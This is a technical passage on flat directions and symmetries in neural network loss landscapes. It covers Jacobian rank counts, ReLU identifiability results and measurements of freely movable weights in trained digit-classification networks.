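The two rows are not proportional, so the rank is 2. The Hessian has two positive eigenvalues, about 58.8 and 3.2, and seven zeros. One possible set of seven independent flat directions is:

| Change | Exactly flat along |
|---|---|
| Add (2, −1, −1) to the outgoing weights | a straight line |
| Change w₃ | a straight line |
| Change b₃ | a straight line |
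| Raise w₂ by t, lower b₂ by 2t | a straight line, for t above −½ |
| Raise w₁ by t, lower b₁ and a₂ by t | a straight line, for t above −2 |
| Raise b₂ by t, lower a₂ | the curve a₂ = 1/(1 + t), for t below ½ |
| Raise w₁ by t, lower a₁ | the curve a₁ = 1/(1 + t) |

The last two are copies of Example B inside a larger network. Lowering a₂ or a₁ by t, instead of following the curve, raises the loss by t⁴ or 5t⁴. Two straight flat directions can also stop being flat when combined. Adding t(2, −1, −1) to the outgoing weights while raising w₃ by t changes the outputs to 1 − t² and 3 − 2t², so the loss is 5t⁴. The change in w₃ now affects the outputs because unit 3's outgoing weight is no longer zero.

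### Where the premises fail

The solution set can be empty, as it is for the two-unit ReLU network with targets 1, −1 and 1, although P − N is 3. Adding units does not always help. For example, a network with one input, one hidden layer and activation σ(z) = z² outputs a parabola, whatever its width. No parabola passes through the values 0, 0, 0 and 1 at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so even 1,000 units with 3,000 parameters cannot fit these four samples. The loss still has a minimum, at the best-fitting parabola. Three coefficients determine that parabola, so the set of best parameters typically has 2,997 dimensions, one more than P − N.

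Constantinescu and Popescu (2024), in *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks*, give a general limit of this kind for polynomial activations. They also prove that one hidden layer with at least N units can fit any N distinct inputs unless the activation is a polynomial of degree N − 2 or less. The result does not cover some extremely irregular activations. Cooper had proved this only for activations that are zero for negative inputs and rise for positive ones. Cooper's version that also gives the dimension requires them to be smooth as well, so it excludes ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. Cooper expects, but has not proved, that solutions exist with far fewer than N units in the last hidden layer.

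A small change to the labels can also matter. If the target in Example B changes from 1 to 0, the loss becomes (vw)² and the solutions are the two axes, which cross at the origin. The Jacobian (w, v) is zero there, so 0 is not a regular value and the theorem does not apply directly. Both Hessian eigenvalues are zero at the origin, but the weights can move only along one axis or the other without raising the loss. A step of (t, t) raises it by t⁴.

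If we change the target to 0.0001, the crossing separates into two smooth curves, as Cooper's theorem predicts, but the loss barely changes. At (0.01, 0.01), which is now a solution, the eigenvalues are 0 and 0.0004, so both directions would still count as nearly flat under most thresholds.

Deep networks have similar crossings at non-zero loss. Cooper considers networks with at least three hidden layers and a smooth, increasing activation that is zero at zero, such as tanh. With ten inputs, three hidden layers of ten units and one output, such a network has 341 parameters. The gradient is zero when the incoming weights and biases of the last two hidden layers are zero, the final outgoing weights are zero, and the output bias equals the average target. At such a point, 340 of the 341 Hessian eigenvalues are also zero. The 330 weights and biases of the hidden layers can move freely if the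 final outgoing weights stay at zero. The final outgoing weights can move freely if the last hidden layer keeps outputting zero. Moving both sets together generally changes the outputs, even though each of these directions has zero curvature.

ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumption, but only where some weighted sum is exactly zero. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) proved a local version of the count for ReLU networks in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*. For parameter settings outside a set of zero volume, the nearby settings that give the same training outputs form a smooth manifold of P − rank(J) dimensions. Almost everywhere, the rank depends on which units are active on which samples.

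Their example is a single ReLU unit with an output bias, f(x) = bσ(ax + c) + d, and the inputs 0, 1 and 2. It has four parameters and three constraints, so the simple count gives one dimension:

| Samples on which the unit is active | Rank of J | Dimensions with the same outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| One | 2 | 2 |
| Two | 3 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

If the unit is silent, only d affects the outputs. If it is active on all three samples, the outputs lie on a straight line, so only two numbers matter, the slope and the intercept. The simple count is right only when the unit is active on exactly two samples, and the cases where it is wrong cover whole regions of parameter space.

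Suppose all three targets are 5. A silent unit with d = 5 fits them, and a, b and c can then move in three dimensions. If we change the targets to 5, 5.01 and 5.03, a silent unit can no longer fit them, and every exact solution has the unit active on two samples. The solution set now has one dimension, as the theorem predicts. But a silent unit with d = 5.013 still has a loss of about 0.0005, and the silent-unit region is as flat as before, even though it no longer contains exact solutions. Training usually stops before the loss is exactly zero, so that region may still matter in practice.

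*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) shows that the simple count is often right for wide ReLU networks with one input. The paper keeps the outgoing weights fixed, so within a region where no unit switches on or off, the outputs are linear in the incoming weights and biases. The solutions in such a region therefore form a straight piece. For N samples and m units, if at least 2N·ln(2N/ε) units have positive outgoing weights and at least as many have negative ones, all but at most a fraction ε of the regions contain solutions, and the set of solutions in each has 2m − N dimensions. With ten samples and ε = 0.1, this requires 106 units of each sign. These 212 units have 424 incoming weights and biases, so in at least 90% of the regions the solutions form a 414-dimensional piece.

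Cross-entropy fails in a different way, because it may have no minimum. Suppose two samples, x = −1 and x = 1, belong to different classes, and the network's output ux is the log-odds of the second class. The loss is 2·ln(1 + e^(−u)), which is about 0.63 at u = 1, 0.013 at u = 5 and 0.00009 at u = 10, and it keeps falling as u grows. The same happens whenever the data are separable (some parameter setting classifies every sample correctly) and the network can scale up its outputs. The set of minima is then empty, so Cooper's theorem can't be used to count flat directions.

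The curvature along u shrinks as the loss does. At u = 10 it is about 0.00009, so the direction looks nearly flat, but going back to u = 0 raises the loss to 1.39. Exactly flat directions still exist. If u is the product vw, the loss is constant along the curve vw = 10, although no point on the curve is a minimum. The count that Bona-Pellissier and colleagues proved applies here because it concerns the outputs and doesn't require a minimum. The loss can have more flat directions than this count gives, because cross-entropy depends only on the differences between a sample's K outputs, so each sample imposes at most K − 1 constraints.

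### When samples impose fewer constraints than expected

Each row of the Jacobian is the gradient of one output on one sample. If some rows are linear combinations of others, the rank is below NK, and there are more than P − NK flat directions.

This can happen when a network discards information about its inputs. Suppose several samples produce identical activations in some hidden layer. The later layers then compute the same thing for each sample, so the gradients with respect to later parameters are identical and only those with respect to earlier parameters can differ. If there are E earlier parameters and one output, the gradients for these samples span at most E + 1 dimensions, however many samples there are. With 50 earlier parameters, 1,000 such samples impose at most 51 independent constraints. ReLU can reduce the number further, because the gradient with respect to a unit's incoming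 weights is zero on any sample where the unit is silent. In the example with the silent unit, all three samples have the same gradient, so together they impose one constraint.

Samples with identical activations get identical outputs, so the network can fit them exactly only if their targets are equal. Targets are often equal in classification, where, for example, all images of the same digit have the same target.

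Gradients can be dependent even when the network has not lost information. If we add a second sample to Example B, with input 2 and target 2, the hidden unit outputs w on the first sample and 2w on the second, so it still distinguishes them. But the gradients, (w, v) and (2w, 2v), are proportional. With two parameters and two constraints, the simple count gives isolated solutions, yet every point on the curve vw = 1 fits both samples.

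Lanzillotta and Hofmann explain more generally why a layer's gradients are often dependent. For each sample, the gradient with respect to a layer's weights is the product of the layer's inputs and the rates at which the network's outputs respond to the layer's weighted sums. If the inputs span r dimensions and the response rates span q, the layer's part of the Jacobian has rank at most rq. For example, a layer whose inputs span 20 dimensions and whose response rates span ten can impose at most 200 independent constraints, even with 10,000 samples and ten outputs.

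The rank can be lower still, because each sample contributes only its own pairing of inputs and response rates. If images of different digits activate different units, the inputs typical of one digit never occur together with the response rates typical of another. Lanzillotta and Hofmann sorted samples into ten groups by the similarity of their response rates in the third hidden layer of one network trained on digits. The missing pairings between groups accounted for 62.2% of the shortfall in rank, compared with 7.2% for random groups of the same sizes.

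At a point where the solution set is smooth, it has at most P − rank(J) dimensions. It has fewer if the loss has zero curvature in some direction but there are no solutions in that direction. Its dimension equals P − rank(J) if the rank is the same at all nearby parameter settings.

Gradients can also be almost dependent. Karhadkar and colleagues point out that the Jacobian loses rank as samples get closer together, because the network distinguishes them less well. For the linear model wx + b with inputs 1 and 1.01, the Jacobian has full rank, and the Hessian eigenvalues are about 8 and 0.00005. The exact count is therefore two constraints, but one is so weak that the loss is almost flat in one direction.

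## Freedom built into the network and freedom that depends on the data

A new training sample adds rows to the Jacobian, so it can remove flat directions. Some directions stay flat however many samples are added, because moving along them doesn't change the output on any input. A parameter change with this property is called a symmetry. The other flat directions exist only because the training set is finite, and moving along them changes the output on some input outside it.

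### Symmetries that exist at any width

A network with one hidden layer outputs a sum over its units, so the order of the units doesn't matter. Swapping two units, along with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, only reorders the terms a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) and a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) in that sum. A layer of m different units has m! orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten units. These are separate points in parameter space, so swapping alone creates no flat direction. For smooth activations, Şimşek and colleagues showed that the orderings are isolated minima if a network has no spare units and its solution is unique up to order, and that adding one unit to each layer joins them into a connected set.

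Rescaling does create flat directions. ReLU and leaky ReLU satisfy σ(cz) = cσ(z) for every positive c, so

(a/c)·σ(c(w·x + b)) = a·σ(w·x + b).

The unit 2·ReLU(x − ½), which fits the data of Example A, becomes ReLU(2x − 1) with c = 2 and 200·ReLU(0.01x − 0.005) with c = 0.01. Because c varies continuously, each hidden unit contributes one flat direction, which follows a curve like the one in Example B. Huang and Deng point out in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2027) that rescaling can also change the curvature of the loss as much as one likes.

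If there is no activation function between two layers, much more freedom exists. The two layers multiply their input by a matrix A and then by a matrix B, and for any invertible m-by-m matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA).

In Example B, M is a single nonzero number c, which turns (v, w) into (v/c, cw). Positive values of c move the weights along one branch of the curve vw = 1, and c = −1 moves them to the other branch. A network with m units has m² flat directions if the rows of A are linearly independent.

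Sareen and colleagues note that the same symmetry exists in attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on the others. Attention multiplies one token's activations by a query matrix and another's by a key matrix, then takes the dot product of the results. Multiplying the query matrix by M and the key matrix by the transposed inverse of M leaves every dot product unchanged. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have dot product 5, and so do (1 + 2t, 2) and (3, 1 − 3t) for every t. With queries and keys of 64 numbers, one attention head has 64² = 4,096 such directions. In models that rotate queries and keys according to token position, the symmetry holds only for matrices M that commute with those rotations.

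Sareen and colleagues describe swapping and rescaling units with a single condition. A layer with activation σ has a symmetry for each invertible matrix M that satisfies M⁻¹σ(Mz) = σ(z) for all z. Every invertible matrix satisfies this if there is no activation, but with ReLU, M can only reorder the units and multiply them by positive numbers.

Other components have symmetries of their own:

- A tanh unit computes the same function if all its weights and its bias change sign, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). This is a discrete change, like swapping.
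- Units that square their weighted sums allow rotations, which produce the continuous set of solutions in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*. For example, x₁² + x₂² equals ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².
- Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so it ignores any amount added to all of them. The lists (1, 2, 6) and (11, 12, 16) both become (−2, −1, 3) before the division. If a linear layer comes directly before the normalisation, all its biases can therefore rise together. Lanzillotta and Hofmann point out that this freedom is exactly flat along straight lines, whereas rescaling usually follows curves.

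### Symmetries that need spare units

With a spare unit, a network can copy one of its other units and share the outgoing weight between the two:

a·σ(w·x + b) = a′·σ(w·x + b) + a″·σ(w·x + b), whenever a′ + a″ = a.

A hidden unit's outgoing weight can be split between two copies of the unit, so 2·ReLU(x − ½) can become 0.7·ReLU(x − ½) + 1.3·ReLU(x − ½), or the two outgoing weights can be 100 and −98. This works for any activation function. With K outputs, each of the K outgoing weights can be split differently, which gives K straight flat directions for each added copy.

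With ReLU, a unit's incoming weights can also be split between two copies. Sareen and colleagues multiply them by positive fractions that add up to 1 and give each copy the full outgoing weight. With fractions ¼ and ¾, the unit 2·ReLU(x − ½) becomes 2·ReLU(x/4 − 1/8) + 2·ReLU(3x/4 − 3/8), which still outputs 1 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 2. Splitting the outgoing weight into ½ and 1½ and then rescaling each copy gives the same result.

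Spare units can also cancel each other. The pair 5·ReLU(x + 3) − 5·ReLU(x + 3) contributes nothing, whatever incoming weight and bias the two units share. Şimşek and colleagues call the units in such a group "zero-type". A group of s units with the same incoming weights and bias has d + 1 free dimensions for those shared values and (s − 1)K for the outgoing weights, which must sum to zero. A group can also be a single unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, such as unit 3 of Example A at outgoing weights (1, 1, 0).

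| Change | Spare units needed | Flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two units | None | None |
| Rescale a ReLU unit | None | 1 per unit |
| Insert M⁻¹M between linear maps | None | m² |
| Rotate m squaring units | None | m(m − 1)/2 |
| Shift all units before layer normalisation | None | d + 1 |
| Copy a unit and split its outgoing weights | 1 per copy | K per copy |
| Cancelling group of s identical units | s | d + 1 + (s − 1)K |

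The counts are for typical weights. Şimşek and colleagues also prove that, for one hidden layer, this list is complete if the activation is smooth and meets a technical condition, and the data consist of infinitely many samples covering the whole input space. Every zero-loss setting can then be obtained from the smallest network that fits the data by swapping, copying and cancelling neurons.

### Freedom that exists only on the training set

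The null-vector slide in Example A connects the outgoing weights (3, 0, −1) and (1, 1, 0), but they give different functions:

| Input x | Output with (3, 0, −1) | Output with (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −½ | −½ | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 1 (training) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (training) | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

Adding the null vector (2, −1, −1) to the weights adds 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x + 1) to the output. This function is zero for x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1, with a triangular dip in between that reaches −1 at x = 0. Subtracting t times the null vector from (3, 0, −1) makes the output at x = 0 equal to t − 1. With t = 1,001, that output is 1,000, and the training loss is still zero.

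So two networks can give identical outputs on every training sample and still disagree by any amount on a new input. Here they disagree only on inputs between −1 and 1, so a test set of inputs above 1 would not reveal the difference.

The effect of a third sample depends on where it is. A sample at x = 0 with target 0 requires the third outgoing weight to be zero, so only (1, 1, 0) fits all three samples. A sample at x = 3 adds the row (3, 2, 4) to the feature matrix, which is twice the second row minus the first. If its target is 5, the outgoing weights can move along the null vector as freely as before. With any other target, no choice of outgoing weights fits all three samples.

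Most of the data-dependent freedom described earlier is equally fragile. A weight attached to a pixel that is black in every training image affects the output once a new image has that pixel lit. A ReLU unit that is inactive on the training set may become active for a new input. Adding (1, −2, 1) to the output weights of the three units with biases −2.2, −2.5 and −2.8 leaves the output unchanged on the samples 1 to 5, but changes it by 0.3 at x = 2.5.

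The seven flat directions for Example A at (1, 1, 0), after unit 2 has moved off its corner, include both kinds of freedom. Four are symmetries: changing unit 3's weight, changing unit 3's bias, rescaling unit 1, and rescaling unit 2. The other three exist because there are only two samples. With enough well-placed samples, the rank of the Jacobian at this point would rise from 2 to 5, and only the four symmetries would remain. Experiments are needed to determine how much of a trained network's measured freedom remains on new inputs.

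### When the function determines the weights

Researchers call a ReLU network's parameters identifiable if swaps and rescalings are the only changes to them that keep the output the same on every input.

*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proves that, with one hidden layer, all parameters outside a set of zero volume are identifiable. Some exceptions are familiar, such as units with zero outgoing weights and units whose incoming weights and biases are positive multiples of each other. The only other exceptions come from the identity σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. If a unit's incoming weights and bias change sign, the output changes by a linear function. When several units change sign together, their linear functions can add up to a constant, which the output bias can absorb.

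Ramakrishnan's example has two inputs and three units:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

The three weighted sums add up to −4 for every input. Flipping all three units and lowering the output bias to −10 therefore gives the same function:

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

Both give −6 at (0, 0) and −5 at (3, 0). The flip is discrete, so it adds a separate solution rather than a flat direction. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick stated in 2023 that only swaps and rescalings remain under certain conditions, which this example also meets. Ramakrishnan concludes that those conditions can at best rule out nearby alternatives.

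The same identity can make units redundant even when no two are copies. Xia and Xu (2025), in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, consider pairs of units that switch at the same boundary but face opposite ways. The combined output of each pair equals one unit plus a linear function. These linear functions add up to a single linear function, which two units and the output bias can produce. Three opposite pairs, or six units, can therefore be replaced by five units. Xia and Xu prove that a network with three or more such pairs always has a surplus unit. If there are no such pairs, no zero weight vectors and no units that are positive multiples of each other, the network never has a surplus unit.

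Depth adds symmetries that involve several layers at once. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input. They found that for typical parameters, the signs of the second hidden layer's incoming weights and biases settle the question. The parameters are not identifiable in exactly three cases:

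1. Some unit in the second layer has only negative weights and a negative bias. It receives no negative inputs, so it is always silent.
2. Some unit in the second layer has only positive weights and a positive bias. It is always active, so raising its bias has the same effect as changing the output biases.
3. Every unit in the second layer has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, and all its other weights and its bias are negative.

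An example of the third case is ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1). The outer unit is active only when x₁ is above 1, so the point where the first inner unit switches on, x₁ = 0, doesn't affect the output and can move. Adding t to that inner unit's bias and subtracting t from the outer unit's gives ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + t) − ReLU(x₂) − 1 − t), which is the same function for every t ≥ −1. At t = −2 the function is different, because the output at (0, 0) becomes 1 instead of 0. This flat direction is a straight line in parameter space that changes biases in two layers, and it needs no spare unit. When the second layer has only one unit, as here, there are also discrete alternatives that compute the same function, such as ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1).

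Each sign pattern takes up an equal share of parameter space, so counting patterns gives the proportion of identifiable settings. That proportion is 17 in 32 with two units in each hidden layer and about 99% with ten. For these networks, Gegenfurtner and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two typical parameter settings compute the same function.

A deeper network can fail to be identifiable even when each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks with three hidden layers in which the first two layers are identifiable together, and so are the last two, but all three together are not.

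*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that a ReLU network of any depth has an open region of parameter space containing only identifiable settings, provided it has at least two inputs and at least two units in every hidden layer. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, and the result does not imply that most parameter settings are identifiable. Grillo and Montúfar also find open regions where the network has no surplus units but its weights can still vary continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function. So removing all surplus units does not guarantee that the function determines the weights.

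*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) gives a complete description, for every depth, of when two networks compute the same function. It translates networks into formulas of a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. Two non-degenerate networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when applying the logic's axioms a finite number of times turns one into the other. Networks with real-valued weights need a larger set of axioms than those with integer weights. The result shows how to get from one equivalent network to another, but it doesn't directly give the number of flat directions at a given setting of the weights.

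### Identifying a network from finitely many samples

These results assume that the output is known on every input, or at least on a whole region. A training set gives only finitely many outputs, and Xia and Xu prove that for ReLU no fixed finite set of inputs is enough to identify every network. For any such set and any m ≥ 2, there are two different networks with m units and no surplus that agree on the whole set. For example, if every unit in both networks switches on only beyond the farthest sample, both networks output zero on all the samples but can differ further out.

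A finite set of samples can identify the function a network computes if the set is chosen for that network. If the network's m units switch at different boundaries, Xia and Xu construct (2m + 2)·m·d samples, where d is the input dimension, that distinguish it from every other m-unit network that computes a different function. With ten units and ten input dimensions, that is 2,200 samples for a network with 121 parameters. But the samples depend on the network, so this does not show that an ordinary training set would identify its function.

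Sigmoid and tanh networks are different because their units have no region where they output exactly zero. Xia and Xu give one finite set of inputs that works for every network with m such units, none of them surplus. It contains (2m(4m − 1)(d − 1) + 1)·2²ᵐ inputs, or about 7.4 billion for ten units and ten-dimensional inputs. They expect smaller sets to be enough in both cases.

The Jacobian gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed to remove all the data-dependent freedom near a given parameter setting. According to Grillo and Montúfar, its largest possible rank, over all parameter settings and all finite sets of inputs, is P minus the number of hidden units, and the missing dimensions are the rescalings. For the CIFAR-10 network with 512 hidden units, the maximum rank is 1,209,866 − 512 = 1,209,354. The network's 500,000 training constraints leave at least 709,866 directions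 that change no training output to first order, and only 512 of these are symmetries at a typical parameter setting. At ten constraints per image, eliminating the rest would take at least 120,936 images, more than twice the number in the training set.

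## How much of a trained network is flat

Theory gives a minimum number of flat directions, or the exact number when its conditions hold. Researchers find the number in a trained network by computing the eigenvalues of its Hessian or by searching for weight changes that leave its outputs the same.

### Early measurements of the Hessian

Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed all the Hessian eigenvalues of small networks, including one with two hidden layers and about 5,000 parameters. After training, nearly all the eigenvalues were close to zero (the "bulk") and a few were much larger (the "outliers"). A few small negative eigenvalues remained even when the loss had stopped falling, so the networks were not exactly at a minimum.

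The number of outliers depended on the data. Sagun and colleagues trained networks to classify points from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters, with one class per cluster, and the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of classes. Adding parameters while keeping the data fixed enlarged the bulk but not the outliers.

Their explanation uses the Hessian's Gauss–Newton term, 2JᵀJ, which must have zero eigenvalues if there are more parameters than constraints. If the samples in a class also have nearly the same gradients, each class contributes about one large eigenvalue and many tiny ones, much as the inputs 1 and 1.01 gave a linear model eigenvalues of about 8 and 0.00005.

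Later work found that the bulk has no clear edge. According to *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022), the eigenvalues of well-trained networks roughly follow a power law, so a plot of size against rank is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. If the exponent were 1, the 100th eigenvalue would be a hundredth of the largest, and lowering the threshold tenfold would leave ten times as many eigenvalues above it. Huang and Deng also note that the bulk has a heavier tail than predicted by the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes matrices built from independent random samples.

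### Splitting the response to a weight change

Even when an eigenvalue is exactly zero, we can't tell from it how far the weights can move. Lanzillotta and Hofmann therefore looked for whole regions, which they call flat oceans, where the outputs stay the same within a small tolerance, usually an average output change of 0.001 per image. A flat ocean must contain the straight line between any two of its points, which excludes curved rescaling paths.

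Their method starts by fixing the slope of every activation function. For each image and each hidden unit, they replace the activation with the straight line that touches it at the unit's current weighted sum. For a ReLU unit, that line is the identity if the unit is active and zero if it is silent. With the slopes fixed, the network's outputs are a polynomial in the weight changes. The true output change is then exactly the sum of three parts:

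- the first-order response, which is the Jacobian times the weight change;
- products of changes in different layers;
- a remainder that appears when activations depart from their straight lines.

For example, the unit 2·ReLU(x − ½) outputs 1 at x = 1, where its weighted sum is ½. If the outgoing weight rises by s and the bias by t, the fixed-slope output is (2 + s)(½ + t) = 1 + ½s + 2t + st. The first-order response is ½s + 2t, and the product term is st. The remainder is zero as long as t is above −½. At s = 0 and t = −1, the fixed-slope output is −1, but the unit has switched off and outputs 0, so the remainder is 1.

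In the digit networks, the products were larger than the remainder throughout training, at least for small steps. This helps because a polynomial that is zero on a small neighbourhood in a linear subspace is zero on the whole subspace. Lanzillotta and Hofmann can therefore use linear algebra to find a subspace where the fixed-slope outputs never change. They can then measure how far the weights can move within it before the remainder noticeably affects the outputs.

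### Where one layer's freedom comes from

When only one layer changes, there are no products, so the free directions are the null vectors of that layer's Jacobian. Suppose the layer has m units, each with m′ inputs and a bias, and let r and q again be the numbers of dimensions that its inputs and its response rates span. Lanzillotta and Hofmann prove that the number of free directions is

m(m′ + 1 − r) + r(m − q) + (rq − rank of the layer's Jacobian).

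The first term counts weight changes that act only on input directions absent from the data. The second counts those that change the weighted sums in ways that never affect the output. The third counts the missing pairings of input and response directions.

The baseline network has three hidden layers of 128 units. In one training run, after 500 passes through the data, the counts on 10,000 training images were:

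| | Second hidden layer | Third hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 16,512 | 16,512 |
| Input directions absent from the data | 0 | 5,376 |
| Weighted-sum changes that never reach the output | 5,418 | 6,786 |
| Missing pairings | 4,165 | 2,534 |
| **Free directions** | **9,583** | **14,696** |
| Independent constraints | 6,929 | 1,816 |

Silent units account for the first two sources in this run. On all 10,000 images, 42 units in the second layer and 78 in the third output zero. Each silent unit in the second layer frees 129 parameters, its incoming weights and bias, for a total of 42 × 129 = 5,418. It also frees its 128 weights into the third layer, which adds 42 × 128 = 5,376. Each silent unit in the third layer frees 87 parameters not included in the 5,376, which adds 78 × 87 = 6,786.

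Missing pairings account for a larger share of the free directions earlier in training. When the same network first reached 0.1% training error, only 2 and 21 units were silent in the two layers, and missing pairings made up 2,433 of 2,691 free directions in the second layer and 5,251 of 8,174 in the third. Nearly all the missing pairings came from units active on only some images.

### Why counting constraints misses these directions

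On the 10,000 images, the baseline network has 67,210 parameters and 100,000 constraints. When each layer changes alone, the second hidden layer has 9,583 free directions, the third hidden layer has 14,696 and the output layer has 780. Together these make 25,059, or 37% of all parameters. If the constraints were as independent as possible, the only flat directions would be symmetries, such as the 384 rescalings of the network's hidden units.

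In the third hidden layer, only 1,816 of the 100,000 constraints are independent. Only 50 of that layer's units are ever active, and their inputs vary in only 87 dimensions, so the layer can have at most 50 × 87 = 4,350 independent constraints, however many images there are. An extra image adds an independent constraint only if it activates a previously inactive unit, contains a new input direction, or combines an active unit with an input direction that had not yet occurred with it.

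Lanzillotta and Hofmann also trained a network on just 1,000 images, which impose 10,000 constraints. Its second and third hidden layers each had 6,512 free directions, exactly the number predicted by subtracting the 10,000 constraints from each layer's 16,512 parameters. On the same 1,000 images, networks trained on all 60,000 had substantially more free directions. The extra freedom in the baseline therefore comes from what training does to the hidden units, not from a shortage of data. More training data can increase it, although the number of free directions did not rise steadily with training set size.

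### Whether several layers can move together

The loss may rise when we move along flat directions in two layers at once, even though moving along either one alone leaves it unchanged. In Example A with outgoing weights (1, 1, 0), and with unit 2 moved off its corner, we can change w₃ or move the outgoing weights along the null vector (2, −1, −1) without changing the loss, but doing both raises it. The example also has four independent flat directions that change only incoming weights and biases. Three are in the earlier list: changing w₃, changing b₃, and moving w₂ and b₂ together. The fourth raises w₁ by t and lowers b₁ and b₂ by t.

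Lanzillotta and Hofmann's test works from the input layer to the output layer. For each image, it lists all the changes in hidden-unit outputs that the chosen changes in earlier layers could cause. A change to the next layer's weights passes if it has no effect on the network's output, either when applied to the layer's original inputs or when applied to any of the listed changes. The test is exact for the fixed-slope network, and the computation it requires grows only polynomially with the size of the network and the number of images.

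In Example A, if we accept the four incoming directions first, the outgoing weights can't move at all. Any change to them would have to be orthogonal to (1, 0, 2) and (2, 1, 3), the units' outputs on the two samples, and to (0, 0, 1), the direction in which unit 3's output can change. Only the zero vector is orthogonal to all three. If we accept the null vector first, two dimensions of incoming changes remain. The total is therefore four in the first case and three in the second, not five.

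The same thing happened in the network trained on 1,000 images. The free directions of its two later hidden layers and output layer add up to 13,034, but only 6,719 remained when the construction started near the input and 7,999 when it started near the output. Nobody has an efficient way to find the largest possible combination in a general nonlinear network.

In the networks with 64 units per layer trained on all the digits, by contrast, all the single-layer directions could be combined. The combined space contained about 94% of the dimensions in which the outputs are constant to first order. In the three training runs, adding the rescaling symmetries left only 18, 6 and 47 dimensions unexplained, out of more than 3,200 in each.

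### Effects of width, depth and training time

The table gives the average share of a layer's parameters that are free directions, over three training runs. At width 512 the full calculation took too much compute, so those figures are lower bounds that count only freedom within single units.

| Units per layer | Second layer, at 0.1% error | Second layer, after 500 epochs | Third layer, at 0.1% error | Third layer, after 500 epochs |
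|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | not reached | 6.7% | not reached | 27.0% |
| 64 | 13.0% | 22.1% | 59.5% | 69.5% |
| 128 | 21.5% | 62.7% | 47.5% | 90.9% |
| 256 | 17.6% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 98.7% |
| 512 | at least 31.8% | at least 96.0% | at least 62.4% | at least 99.8% |

After 500 epochs (passes through the training data), wider networks are clearly flatter, but the trend with width is irregular when networks are compared at equal accuracy. The baseline networks reached 0.1% error within 50 epochs, so most of the second layer's free directions appeared during the long training afterwards, as more units became inactive. Directions that were already free at 0.1% error mostly stayed free, with more than 99% of that subspace, on average, still in the free subspace at epoch 500.

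Adding depth reduces the share of freely movable weights in early layers. With 128 units per layer, the second layer's share after 500 epochs was 79.9% in a network with two hidden layers, 62.7% with three, 14.3% with four and zero with five. The last hidden layer's share rose from 79.9% to 96.9% over the same range.

### What happens on new images

Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured how many free directions stay free on new inputs by adding 10,000 images to the 10,000 they had analysed, without changing the trained networks. At epoch 500, 93.8–99.0% of the free directions in the second and third layers stayed free, whether the extra images came from the training set or the test set. At 0.1% error, 68–84% stayed free in the second layer and 89–95% in the third.

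Unfamiliar images removed few more free directions. With images of random noise, 99.9% of the second layer's free directions and 98.9% of the third layer's remained free. With photographs of house numbers, 98.4% and 97.2% did. Some of these directions may be true symmetries, since some deeper ReLU units output zero on every input, but remaining free on 10,000 extra images doesn't prove this.

In the first hidden layer, by contrast, all the free directions measured disappeared on a larger set of images. That layer holds 32,896 of the baseline's 67,210 parameters, so the high percentages for the later layers don't describe the whole network.

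### How far the weights can move

Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured how far the weights can move with little change in output. They drew random directions from the flat subspace, moved the weights along them in steps, and recorded the output change at each step. In every fully connected ReLU network they tested, the output changed by less than 0.001 along at least 90% of directions up to a distance of 0.316, with 95% confidence. For convolutional networks late in training, the distance reached 1. These distances are at least 100 times those for random directions in the full parameter space, but they are still short compared with the baseline network's full parameter vector, which has a length of about 77 at epoch 500.

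The distance to the first switch of a ReLU unit greatly understates this freedom. In networks with 64 units per layer, some unit typically switched on or off for some image at a distance of 0.03 to 0.3, but the output did not visibly change until about 3. A single switch for one image may barely change the output, and later layers can weaken the change further. Lanzillotta and Hofmann added a training penalty that pushes weighted sums away from zero. It moved the first switch 3 to 100 times further away, but the distance at which the output visibly changed stayed the same in five of six runs.

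They also compared the flat subspaces with the Hessian's null space, which they defined as the span of the eigenvectors with eigenvalues within 10⁻¹⁴ of zero. In the networks with 64 units per layer, which have 25,418 parameters, the flat subspaces had 4,088 dimensions on average (16%) and contained almost all of the null space. A random subspace of the same size would contain only 14–18% of it. So in these networks, the weights could almost always move a finite distance along a direction of zero curvature without changing the loss, unlike in Example B, where the loss grows as t⁴ along such a direction.

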